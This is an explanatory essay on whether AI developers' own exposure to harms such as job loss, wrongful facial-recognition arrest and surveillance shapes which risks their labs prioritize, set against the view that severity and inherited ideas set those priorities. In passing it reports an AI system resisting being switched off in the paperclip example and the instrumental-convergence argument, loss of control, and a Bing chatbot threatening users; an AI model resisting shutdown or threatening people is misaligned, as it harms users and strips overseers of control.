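# How AI developers' personal exposure to harm affects which risks their companies prioritize

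## The harms, the developers and what it means to be exposed

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models. These labs also study the dangers of what they build, write rules for handling those dangers and press governments to act on them. They give some dangers more attention than others. One proposed explanation is that their priorities depend on which harms could happen to the people who work there.

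AI developers are more exposed to some of AI's potential harms than to others. If an AI system caused human extinction, a lab researcher would die along with everyone else. The same researcher would not lose a job when an insurer replaced its claims clerks with a model, and probably would not be the innocent man whom police software matched to footage of a burglary. If a camera identified a protester at a march and logged the name, the researcher may or may not have been there. Critics argue that this difference in exposure steers the labs' priorities, while others attribute those priorities to the severity of the risks, the ideas the founders brought with them, or commercial and legal pressure.

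### Four harms

Extinction is the extreme end of existential risk, a term that also covers any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, retells the best-known example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone gives a superintelligent system the goal of making paperclips and it kills people because they might switch it off and because it can use the material in their bodies. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe a less exotic possibility, in which people with hostile aims use AI to design a pathogen. AI has never caused such a catastrophe, so every estimate of the risk rests on argument. Catastrophic risk is a wider term that covers extinction, mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

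The insurer might lay off thirty-four of its forty clerks and keep six to deal with the claims that the model gets wrong. The thirty-four would lose their wages, and the six who stay may find it harder to ask for a raise.

Discrimination means that an AI system treats members of some group worse than others, or makes more mistakes about them. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that in January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old British Asian software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away in a city he had never visited. They held him for almost ten hours. Face-matching software had linked his old mugshot to a suspect who, he said, looked about ten years younger. Officers had also compared the two faces themselves before the arrest, so the software was not solely responsible. *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian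 man for burglary* (Wilding and Booth) reports that in government-commissioned tests, the software at certain settings produced false positives at a rate of 5.5% for black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests describes the problem more mildly, saying that at the setting police use, the software wrongly returned people from some groups more often "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office has bought replacement software.

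Surveillance can hurt people even when the software makes no mistakes. The force that arrested Choudhury also scans passers-by with live cameras, and Wilding and Booth report around 100,000 faces scanned and six arrests. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live scanning, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology briefing office. If police point such cameras at a march, some people will stay at home next time. Surveillance can also affect some groups more than others. In South Wales, where officers can also scan a face with a smartphone, ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people officers chose to scan in 2025 but about 7% of the population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. The count is small, at 271 people, but the 24% figure is also well above ethnic minorities' 11% share of arrests.

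Job loss, discrimination and surveillance are distributed harms, meaning they hurt some people much more than others, whether now or in the future.

### How smaller harms could add up

This sorting suggests that distributed harms stay limited, however painful. Several writers dispute that, and they start from different harms.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from job loss. It argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. In the US, workers receive around 60% of output as pay, consumer spending drives about 70% of it, and governments depend on the resulting taxes. If AI did nearly all the work, people would lose their pay and, with it, their influence over what firms produce. A state that taxed AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens, and the firms that gained could spend their money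 on shaping policy and public opinion in their own favor. In a milder version, people remain comfortable on investments or government payments but lose their influence. In the worst version, they can no longer secure food and land, and may die out. The argument doesn't require any AI system to plot against people, but it does require AI to replace human labor almost everywhere, which is far more than it has replaced so far.

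Surveillance could lead to existential catastrophe more directly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. They point out that a repressive regime that used AI monitoring to make itself permanent would meet this definition even if everyone survived. They give no probability for such a regime. They also describe AI's present effects as risk factors, which don't cause an existential catastrophe themselves but make one more likely, just as a war between great powers makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely.

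Kasirzadeh generalizes the idea by distinguishing what she calls the decisive hypothesis, in which catastrophe comes as one abrupt event, from the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a shock causes a collapse from which nobody can recover. In her 2035 scenario, manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, lost trust, unstable markets and rights violations have already weakened the world when a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, and unrest and war follow. Critics might object that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, but she replies that none was so tightly connected. This plausibly explains why trouble would spread faster, but not why recovery would be impossible. The shock in her scenario is also a cyberattack, which labs already count as a catastrophic risk, and she leaves the question of how much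 the slower harms contribute to future simulations.

If any of these accounts is right, developers may be only temporarily protected from distributed harms. The accounts also make labs' work harder to classify, since a researcher might study surveillance to protect today's protesters or because they fear a permanent dictatorship. Slow damage may also attract less notice, regardless of who would suffer from it. The position paper *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that people find a single disaster easier to imagine than harm that builds up through daily use.

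### Personal exposure

Among the meanings of "risk" that Kasirzadeh lists is probability multiplied by consequence. A 1% chance of wrong medical advice, at an average cost of $500,000 in liability, comes to $5,000 per consultation. Personal exposure applies the same multiplication to one person:

personal exposure = chance that the harm reaches the person × what the person would lose

Both terms already reflect any protection from wealth, status or citizenship. A wealthy person can, for instance, lower the first term by living in a district that police rarely scan and the second by hiring a lawyer.

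Wrongful arrest shows why the second term matters. Few cases linked to facial recognition are known. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen in recent years. The losses vary widely. Choudhury was released at two in the morning and missed a day's work, but he now has a second arrest to explain when government clients ask for security clearance. A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false match, according to McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a man who lost $45,000 and, for a time, contact with his daughter. Different police forces and legal systems handled these cases, so comparing them can't show how much a good job or a good lawyer helps.

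Evidence of innocence also offers some protection, but it is unreliable. Police took Choudhury into custody even though he offered proof of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. In Kentucky, prosecutors dropped a check fraud case against Alain Vizcay Osorio after he showed that he had not been at the bank, but he had already been to jail. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge has since let his lawsuit proceed, ruling that police may not arrest someone solely on an uncorroborated AI match.

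Extinction would kill AI developers along with everyone else. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the coming century, a figure that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite. Anyone who accepts an estimate that high has a large personal exposure, and developers have no more of it than their neighbors. If the critics are right, developers differ from other people in having less to fear from AI's other harms. This difference is called asymmetric exposure.

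When economists write about "exposure" to AI, they usually mean occupational exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or is already doing. This differs from personal exposure to harm because it doesn't cover whether the employer will cut staff or what happens to the person afterwards. A programmer with valuable shares may have little to lose but score higher on occupational exposure than a clerk who may face ruin, with rent due and no savings, in a job that AI can only half do.

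### Who counts as a developer

Developers are the leaders, researchers and engineers at the labs. Leaders decide how much a lab spends, which rules it adopts and what it asks of governments. Researchers and engineers have some freedom over what they study, and can object or quit, but someone else sets their budget. Their exposure to harm can also differ from that of leaders, since a collapse in demand for programmers could end a young engineer's career but leave a founder wealthy.

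Contractors and data workers, who label examples and grade models' answers, help build AI systems but usually have no say over a lab's agenda. Including them in a figure for "people who work on AI" could make the workforce look more exposed to job loss than the people in charge are. Leaving them out and treating every employee as a wealthy founder would make the workforce look less exposed than it is. The claim that exposure shapes priorities holds only if the people who are sheltered from harm are also the ones who set priorities, and checking that requires separate figures for decision-makers and other workers.

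### "AI safety" and "AI ethics"

Researchers who study AI's harms have split into two communities, one focused roughly on catastrophic risk and the other on distributed harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and note the influence of effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing existential risk as a moral priority. AI ethics gained momentum when algorithms already in use began to cause visible, documented harm, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), and it gives a central place to the experience of the people affected. Ethics researchers complain that speculative catastrophes draw money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now, while safety researchers complain that engineers cannot build a demand for "justice" into a model. In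 6,442 conference papers, Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed on one side of the divide, although half of the researchers with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed 95.4% of 3,555 papers as disengaged from the other field. However, a paper gets the lowest engagement score just by not mentioning the other field, and they found only 32 papers that set out to discredit the other side.

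### Five signs of a lab's priorities

No one outside a lab can observe its priorities directly. Outsiders have five kinds of evidence, and each can mislead.

- Papers show what researchers chose to finish and publish. Counts of them depend heavily on definitions. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had a language model put each of 69,290 conference papers into exactly one class, with discrimination listed under ethics and loss of control under safety. A paper on racial bias will therefore tend to land in ethics whoever wrote it, and the authors openly call the definitions their main design decision. Conference counts also describe a whole field rather than one lab, and they miss much safety work that appears only as preprints and blog posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints from 35 labs and individual researchers for that reason.

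- Safety rules commit a lab in writing. The main ones are frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. Silva and Oduro note that most contain no trigger for discrimination, with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the model developer Cohere as exceptions. But a lab may test for bias under some other policy, and a rule on paper may go unenforced.

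- Money is harder to fake than a promise. The trouble is that labs need not publish a breakdown, and work on distributed harms may sit in a legal or product team's budget under a name that no outsider would recognize. Spending on reliability can also serve safety and sales at once, with no way to divide the bill.

- Lobbying shows what a lab will spend effort on when a law is at stake. A total says little about which clause the lab wanted changed, or whether it wanted the clause stronger or weaker. Trade associations can also argue for positions that a member would rather not defend under its own name.

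- Public statements are the easiest evidence to collect and the cheapest for a lab to produce. An executive who warns of extinction may be sincere, may be courting regulators or recruits, or may just be answering the question that the interviewer asked. Silence is ambiguous too, since a lab's lawyers may advise against discussing a harm for which someone could sue.

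## The view that developers' own exposure sets the priorities

According to the exposure view, developers' personal exposure to harm helps determine which risks labs prioritize. A researcher whom police have never stopped because of a facial recognition match may sincerely rank wrongful arrest far below human extinction. Critics who hold this view argue that the same researcher might rank the two differently after being wrongly arrested and jailed overnight.

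### What the critics claim

Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, made an early version of this argument in 2016. In *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, published in the New York Times, she dismissed warnings about superintelligence from Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom as "hand-wringing" that distracted people from the sexism and racism in software already in use. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", and that perhaps the biggest threat to them was "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator". For people who already face bias, she wrote, "the threats are here". The metaphor suggests that people at the top of society have little to fear except something that could displace them. Crawford hedged her claim with "perhaps", but she was less guarded in a tweet reposted by pennmkse, which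 said the essay explained "why billionaires fear the rise of an AI apex predator".

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, most directly made the claim that AI developers prioritize the risks that could affect them personally. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google to warn that AI could destroy humanity. He told CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google had fired, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker paraphrased his remark as "Those aren't existential to me. I have millions of dollars". Still speaking as Hinton, she said he could be affected by a superintelligence that left men like him no longer the most powerful beings in the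 world. Her claim about the cause of his priorities rests on her reading of one remark, and Hinton did not respond to the magazine. He may just have meant that biased software doesn't threaten humanity's survival.

Whittaker made a different argument in a Slate interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She said that low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people already face threats from AI, and that treating a risk as big enough only when it reaches everyone means waiting until it reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world". She added that nobody says this out loud, but the structure of the argument implies it. Her objection concerns whose losses count rather than why anyone holds the view, so it would stand even if every developer were poor.

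Gebru attributes the industry's fear of AI to both privilege and strategy. She told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that billionaires are "so privileged they can't think of anything else in the world attacking them", and compared their fear of AI to their worries about bunkers. In the same interview, she said that OpenAI and Anthropic had been amplifying the danger ahead of stock market listings and defense contracts. A month earlier, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she had accused tech leaders of marketing their systems as superintelligent and lobbying to police themselves, so that existing laws would not make them liable. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

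These accusations differ on whether the fear is sincere. A billionaire who fears extinction because nothing else threatens him is really afraid, but someone can talk about extinction to win contracts or lighter regulation without fearing it. Both may happen, even in the same person, but only the sincere fear supports the exposure view, and the strategic talk belongs to the commercial view.

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, focuses on people whom AI has already harmed, including herself. In the New York Times' *When the robot doesn't see dark skin* (2018), she recalled borrowing her white roommate's face to finish a college assignment because the robot she was programming could not detect her own. She attributed such failures to the priorities and prejudices, "conscious and unconscious", of the people who design AI systems. She calls this the "coded gaze", which WFDD quotes her describing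 as a matter of "whose preferences and priorities are baked in". In 2023 she also argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and lawmakers' attention. Buolamwini therefore connects designers' lives to flaws in their products, but she doesn't claim that a sheltered life makes a developer fear human extinction.

The people the critics name are mostly rich and famous. Gebru names Musk and the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, and Crawford's examples include Bostrom, a philosopher who has never run a lab. The argument can explain what labs do only if it also applies to the people who direct research and write policy there, which the critics mostly leave implicit.

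### Situated knowledge and the privilege hazard

The critics' argument closely resembles feminist standpoint theory in philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* reduces the theory to three claims: knowledge is socially situated, meaning that what people know depends partly on their place in society; marginalized groups are better placed than others to notice some things and ask some questions; and research, especially on power, should begin with the lives of those groups.

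The phrase "situated knowledge" comes from Donna Haraway, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a proponent of standpoint theory. Rebus Community's *Feminist Epistemologies* explains that the idea allows for universal truths and denies only that people can see them from no particular position. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) opens with Haraway's remark that feminist objectivity simply means situated knowledges, then asks what "strong objectivity" would be. She answers that it starts from the experience of people whom science has excluded and uses that experience to criticize standards that pass for neutral, a position she also defends in *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*.

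A lab economist studying the insurer's claims clerks from the office might ask how many of their tasks a model can do. Starting with the clerks' own circumstances, the economist might instead ask who has two months' rent saved, or whether the six who keep their jobs now dare to ask for a raise. Gebru has tried to build that second approach into an organization, the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Fortune (2022) describes as studying AI from the perspective of the places and people most likely to suffer its harms.

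In *The Power Chapter* of their book *Data Feminism*, D'Ignazio and Klein (2020) apply similar ideas to the people who build data systems. They ask the reader to imagine a straight white man with technical credentials who applies for a home or a credit card. Businesses want him as a customer and his paperwork goes through, so he never has reason to wonder how the process treats anyone else. They call this failure to notice the "privilege hazard". They argue that good educations and professional honors leave people "poorly equipped to recognize instances of oppression". They add that the harm is usually unintentional and comes from "the ignorance of being on top".

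D'Ignazio and Klein open with an example from medicine. Black women in the US die from pregnancy-related causes at more than three times the rate of white women, and Black women's groups had campaigned about this for decades. The national press began to pay closer attention around the time that the tennis star Serena Williams described nearly dying after childbirth. Williams had to demand extra tests, and she said her doctors agreed because she was famous. The case fits Whittaker's complaint that a harm counts only once it reaches someone important. However, a good salary is weak evidence that someone is safe from discrimination. D'Ignazio and Klein cite data in which Black women with college degrees had more severe complications than white women without high school diplomas, and Alvi Choudhury, whom police arrested after a false face match, was a software engineer.

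Standpoint theory supports only part of the exposure view. It offers a reason why sheltered people overlook bias, but not why they would worry about extinction in particular. It also gives no reason to think that some people can judge the likelihood of extinction better than others. A man whom software has misidentified knows something about face matching that its designers may not, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Standpoint theorists also don't think that belonging to a marginalized group is enough to give someone a standpoint, which they see as a critical view that people work out together. A lab therefore could not acquire one by hiring a single person.

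### How exposure could shape a lab's agenda

Self-interest is the simplest mechanism. People try to prevent what could hurt them, and a wealthy developer may have more to fear from a rogue AI than from a layoff. But self-interest explains why developers worry about extinction better than it explains why they work to prevent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher's career lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and that the researcher values their own life at $10 million. The personal benefit is then worth $10, and a selfish researcher would gain more from an ordinary precaution such as buying a bicycle helmet. A chief executive with a thousand times the influence would gain $10,000, which is trivial to a billionaire. Few people choose a career by such calculations, and fear may steer them without any. But self-interest more easily explains why a developer would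 ignore the claims clerks, since helping them takes effort and doesn't protect the developer.

A second possibility is that developers would care about a harm if they noticed it. As a graduate student at MIT, Buolamwini found that face-detection software could not detect her face but detected one she had drawn on her hand, and that it worked perfectly when she put on a white mask. *“Data Feminism” Presents an Intersectional Feminist Way to Think About Data Science* (2020), an excerpt from *Data Feminism*, reports that no coder, tester or user had spotted the problem or "even thought to look". Men made up 78% of the faces in a dataset that developers commonly used for testing. Buolamwini and Gebru found that three commercial systems were up to 44 times more likely to misclassify darker-skinned women than lighter-skinned men.

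If developers neglected these harms only because they didn't know about them, publishing numbers like these would solve the problem. Newspapers now constantly cover AI's effects on jobs, policing and discrimination, so ignorance would not explain why a lab still neglected those harms. D'Ignazio and Klein might reply that reading an error rate is a poor substitute for living with the errors. They use the activist Anita Gurumurthy's phrase "the empiricism of lived experience" to describe what privileged people lack.

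Who joins and who leaves a company affects what its staff can notice. D'Ignazio and Klein report that women held 26% of US computing and mathematical jobs in figures released in 2018, and made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. These figures are old, and gender is only a rough guide to personal exposure. According to Fast Company, Google fired Gebru in 2020 for refusing to withdraw a paper about AI's harms to marginalized people. Whittaker says that Google forced her out in 2019 after she organized against a military drone contract, while Google says that she chose to leave. She said "You don't mess with the money like that", attributing her departure to revenue rather than to sheltered colleagues.

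Hiring also makes the effect of exposure hard to separate from the effect of ideas. If a lab recruits from a circle of people who already fear extinction and also tend to be well off, its staff will be both worried and sheltered. An outsider who saw only the resulting team could not tell which trait had produced its agenda.

Finally, whoever defines "catastrophe" decides what a safety team is supposed to prevent. If a lab reserves the word for events that kill thousands of people at once, a million layoffs won't qualify, however much the staff care about them. Whittaker disagreed with Hinton partly over the word "existential", because she thinks AI already threatens the existence of some people. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy parties in the global North treat extinction as the most important risk while "remaining ignorant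 of actual suffering". It gives the example of online misinformation in Kenya, which caused harm before today's language models existed. The paper accepts that existential risk deserves some attention, but urges readers to ask "whose livelihood is at stake in such a fear".

A lab's definition of catastrophe can outlast the people who wrote it, so a lab that hired more widely might keep the same priorities until someone changed the definition. Whittaker told Context that meaningful regulation will come from the people most at risk of harm, once they build enough power to make demands. There is also a decent argument for a narrow definition, because a lab that called every serious harm a catastrophe would find it hard to say which harms should make it stop training a model.

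None of these mechanisms explains why equally sheltered people disagree. In 2023 Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, said it was absurd to spend all our time debating extinction, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate problems. Both men were about as safe from layoffs and wrongful arrest as Hinton was, so exposure is at most one influence among several.

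### A weighted sum

A small model helps to show what kind of evidence could support the exposure view. Suppose that a developer ranks harms by combining two losses:

priority = w × the developer's own expected loss + (1 − w) × society's expected loss

The developer's personal exposure is their own expected loss. Both losses are on one scale, with society's loss averaged per person and death counting as 100 points. The weight w runs from 0, for an impartial developer who counts as one person among billions, to 1, for a wholly selfish developer.

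The numbers in this example are invented. The average person has a 20% chance of losing a job to AI and would lose 10 points if that happened, for an expected loss of 2. A developer has a 5% chance and would lose only 2 points because of savings, for an expected loss of 0.1. Everyone would lose 100 points from extinction, so a 10% chance of it gives both the developer and the average person an expected loss of 10.

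| Harm (invented numbers) | Developer's loss | Society's loss | Priority if w = 0 | Priority if w = 0.5 | Priority if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 10% chance | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Extinction, 1% chance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Job loss | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 1.05 | 0.1 |

Extinction's score is the same in every column because the developer would lose what everyone else would lose. At a 10% chance, extinction comes first whether the developer is selfless or selfish, so a lab that puts it first hasn't shown which its people are. At a 1% chance, the weight matters: job loss comes first until w reaches about 0.53, and extinction comes first after that. To judge selfishness from a lab's priorities, an outsider would have to know how likely the developer thinks extinction is.

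Developers with different degrees of selfishness and different beliefs about risk can divide their attention in the same way, so measuring a lab's attention isn't enough to tell how selfish its developers are. If extinction gets 9.5 times as much attention as job loss, the developer could be impartial and put the chance of extinction at 19%, half-selfish and put it at 10%, or wholly selfish and put it at just under 1%. Surveys could ask developers for their estimates, but if exposure affects what people fear, it may affect the estimates too.

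Gebru's conversation with Musk shows the same ambiguity. She told Duran that in 2015 she asked Musk why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. He replied that climate change would not kill every single human and that AI could. An impartial person might well give that answer, since no harm is larger than the death of everyone, but so might someone concerned mainly with his own survival, since he would die too.

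A change in developers' own exposure would be more informative. Suppose AI began to replace programmers, and the developer's expected loss from job loss rose from 0.1 to 3. Developers are a tiny part of the population, so society's average would hardly change. The impartial developer would still weight job loss at about 2, while the half-selfish one would raise its weight from 1.05 to about 2.5.

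The model fits extinction best and most other catastrophes less well. A billionaire with a working bunker may have less to lose from an engineered pandemic than his neighbors do. Someone who fears losing his place at the top, as Whittaker imagines Hinton does, has more to lose from an AI takeover than most people do. If the lives of future generations count, society loses far more from extinction than the developer does, so impartial people should care about it more than selfish people do. The formula also leaves out what a lab can do about a harm and what doing it would cost the business.

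### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Critics often add that talk of extinction draws attention away from other risks. This claim doesn't depend on the exposure view. Developers could neglect bias because it never affects them, even if talk of extinction displaced nothing, and a sincere warning could still distract its audience. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes the distraction argument "Regardless of what these CEOs and their employees actually believe". She finds it suspicious that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown just as public opposition to data centers was growing. *Nature*'s editors made a milder version of the complaint in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, which answers them, quotes their view that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

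In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such talk distracts the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the US and the rest in the UK. Some participants saw five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

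The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points, when they should have fallen if people had a limited amount of worry. One result favored the critics. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the study's many comparisons. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Across the groups, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

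This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of them. Survey respondents can also rate every risk as worrying, while a legislature with one free hearing slot has to choose. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes carefully and rightly limits her conclusion to saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

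When warnings about extinction multiplied in the spring of 2023, money and official attention did not obviously shift away from present harms, at least at first. That year the Ford and MacArthur foundations awarded major grants to groups that work on those harms, including Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and Gebru's institute. In November ten American philanthropies announced that they would give such work more than $200 million. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. The UK's AI Safety Summit a few days later fits the critics' account better, since three of its four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to extinction.

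Google searches show a similar pattern. Interest in Gebru, Whittaker, Buolamwini and other critics held steady or rose after the warnings. In search data from January 2022 onward, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in interest in copyright. For most other topics, the relationship could not be distinguished from zero. This evidence doesn't establish what would have happened without the warnings. Interest in AI was growing everywhere in 2023, and work on present harms might have grown even faster if extinction had stayed out of the news. Foundations also plan their grants months ahead, so some of the funding may have been decided before the warnings.

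The experiments and the figures on grants and searches don't cover AI labs, where the trade-off could be sharper. A team that spends a month testing whether a model can help design a pathogen can't spend that month testing whether it turns down job applicants because they are women.

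## The view that severity and inherited ideas set the priorities

One view is that labs prioritize the risks their staff believe are worst, and that staff got those beliefs from arguments they came across, often long before they worked at a lab. A team that tests a model for pathogen design instead of hiring bias may think that a pathogen would do more harm. If this view is right, a developer whom police had wrongly arrested would probably still put extinction first.

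### The case for putting extinction first

The argument begins with the claim that extinction would end everything else people care about, including progress against bias or poverty. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, wrote in Time in April 2023 that if superintelligent AI wiped out humanity, "all other risks will stop mattering". Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) similarly argues that efforts to help society cope with AI would be meaningless if nobody survived.

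Hinton may have reasoned the same way. He ranked "the idea of these things getting more intelligent than us and taking over" above Gebru's concerns. Whittaker attributed this to self-interest, but he could also have been ranking the dangers by how many people would die.

The size of the loss can make up for a low probability. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as died in the Second World War. Effective altruists often also count the people who would never be born, which makes the loss far larger. This calculation doesn't depend on selfishness, and the selfless developer in the weighted-loss model likewise put extinction first once its chance was high enough.

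Extinction also leaves nobody to correct the mistake, whereas a court can compensate Choudhury for his arrest, a government can support the laid-off claims clerks, and the Home Office could replace its face-matching software. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, as expecting that if people build superintelligence without better safeguards, "we will permanently lose control of it". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he sees a "meaningful risk" of this "in the very near term". Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its accidents, but they could not do that after extinction or a permanent loss of control, so they have to do the safety work beforehand.

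Like extinction, though, distributed harms can be permanent. Nobody can give the Tennessee woman back her six months in jail. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that a surveillance state that could never be overthrown would also be permanent.

The last premise is that few people worked on the problem. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on existential risk from AI. Neglect makes each additional researcher more useful, because the easiest work hasn't been done yet, though it doesn't make the risk itself worse. The labs now employ whole teams on catastrophic risk, so this premise has weakened more than the others and deserves less weight than it did in 2015.

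The argument is weakest on probability, which nobody can measure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was asked. A change that large would cut 80 million expected deaths to about 80. Many AI researchers also consider the problem important but don't accept that it should come first. The paper's survey presented a version of the alignment problem from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a powerful system could follow its instructions to the letter and still do something nobody wanted. Of the respondents, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think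 it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

### Whether the two concerns compete

Prioritizing extinction risk need not mean neglecting other harms. In May 2023, AI professors and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Brauner and Chan, two researchers who helped draft it and collect signatures, responded in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) to the charge that the statement distracted from present harms. They argue that these harms and extinction risk share root causes.

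One cause is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. Brauner and Chan cite a health system's algorithm meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a stand-in for need, and because less money had gone to Black patients, it discriminated against them. A far more capable system pursuing a badly chosen goal would have the same fault and much more power. The other cause is competition without accountability. Microsoft rushed out a Bing chatbot that threatened users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency, then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud.

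Brauner and Chan propose remedies that would help with both kinds of harm, including independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions and more public money for research outside the companies. This is a good case for laws that cover both, since an auditor with access to a model can check it for bias and for dangerous capabilities. It is less helpful to a lab deciding how to use its staff because, as Brauner and Chan concede, the work sometimes differs. Correcting a hospital algorithm won't stop someone from asking a chatbot how to make a pathogen. But if the two kinds of harm share causes, a lab that fears extinction has its own reason to study bias, and it can't justify neglecting bias by severity alone.

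### How the belief reached the labs

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded a small nonprofit to build superintelligent AI as soon as possible. He then concluded that such a system would be dangerous by default, and spent years arguing this in essays, many of them on LessWrong, a discussion site he started in 2009. Bostrom gave the argument an academic form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One of the book's central ideas is instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to stay switched on and gather resources, because it can achieve little if it is switched off or has no resources.

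Effective altruism supplied recruits and money. By the mid-2010s, many of its members considered AI the most important cause. 80,000 Hours encouraged graduates to work on the problem, and Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to the movement, awarded OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

All three labs had founders who already held the belief:

- **DeepMind (2010).** Shane Legg, a co-founder, said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. He and Demis Hassabis found an early investor in Peter Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky's nonprofit organized.

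- **OpenAI (2015).** Musk recommended *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers in 2014. In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". They helped to found OpenAI that December.

- **Anthropic (2021).** Dario Amodei, who had co-written an influential paper on AI accidents in 2016, left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, partly over safety. Jaan Tallinn, who had also backed DeepMind, led the first investment round.

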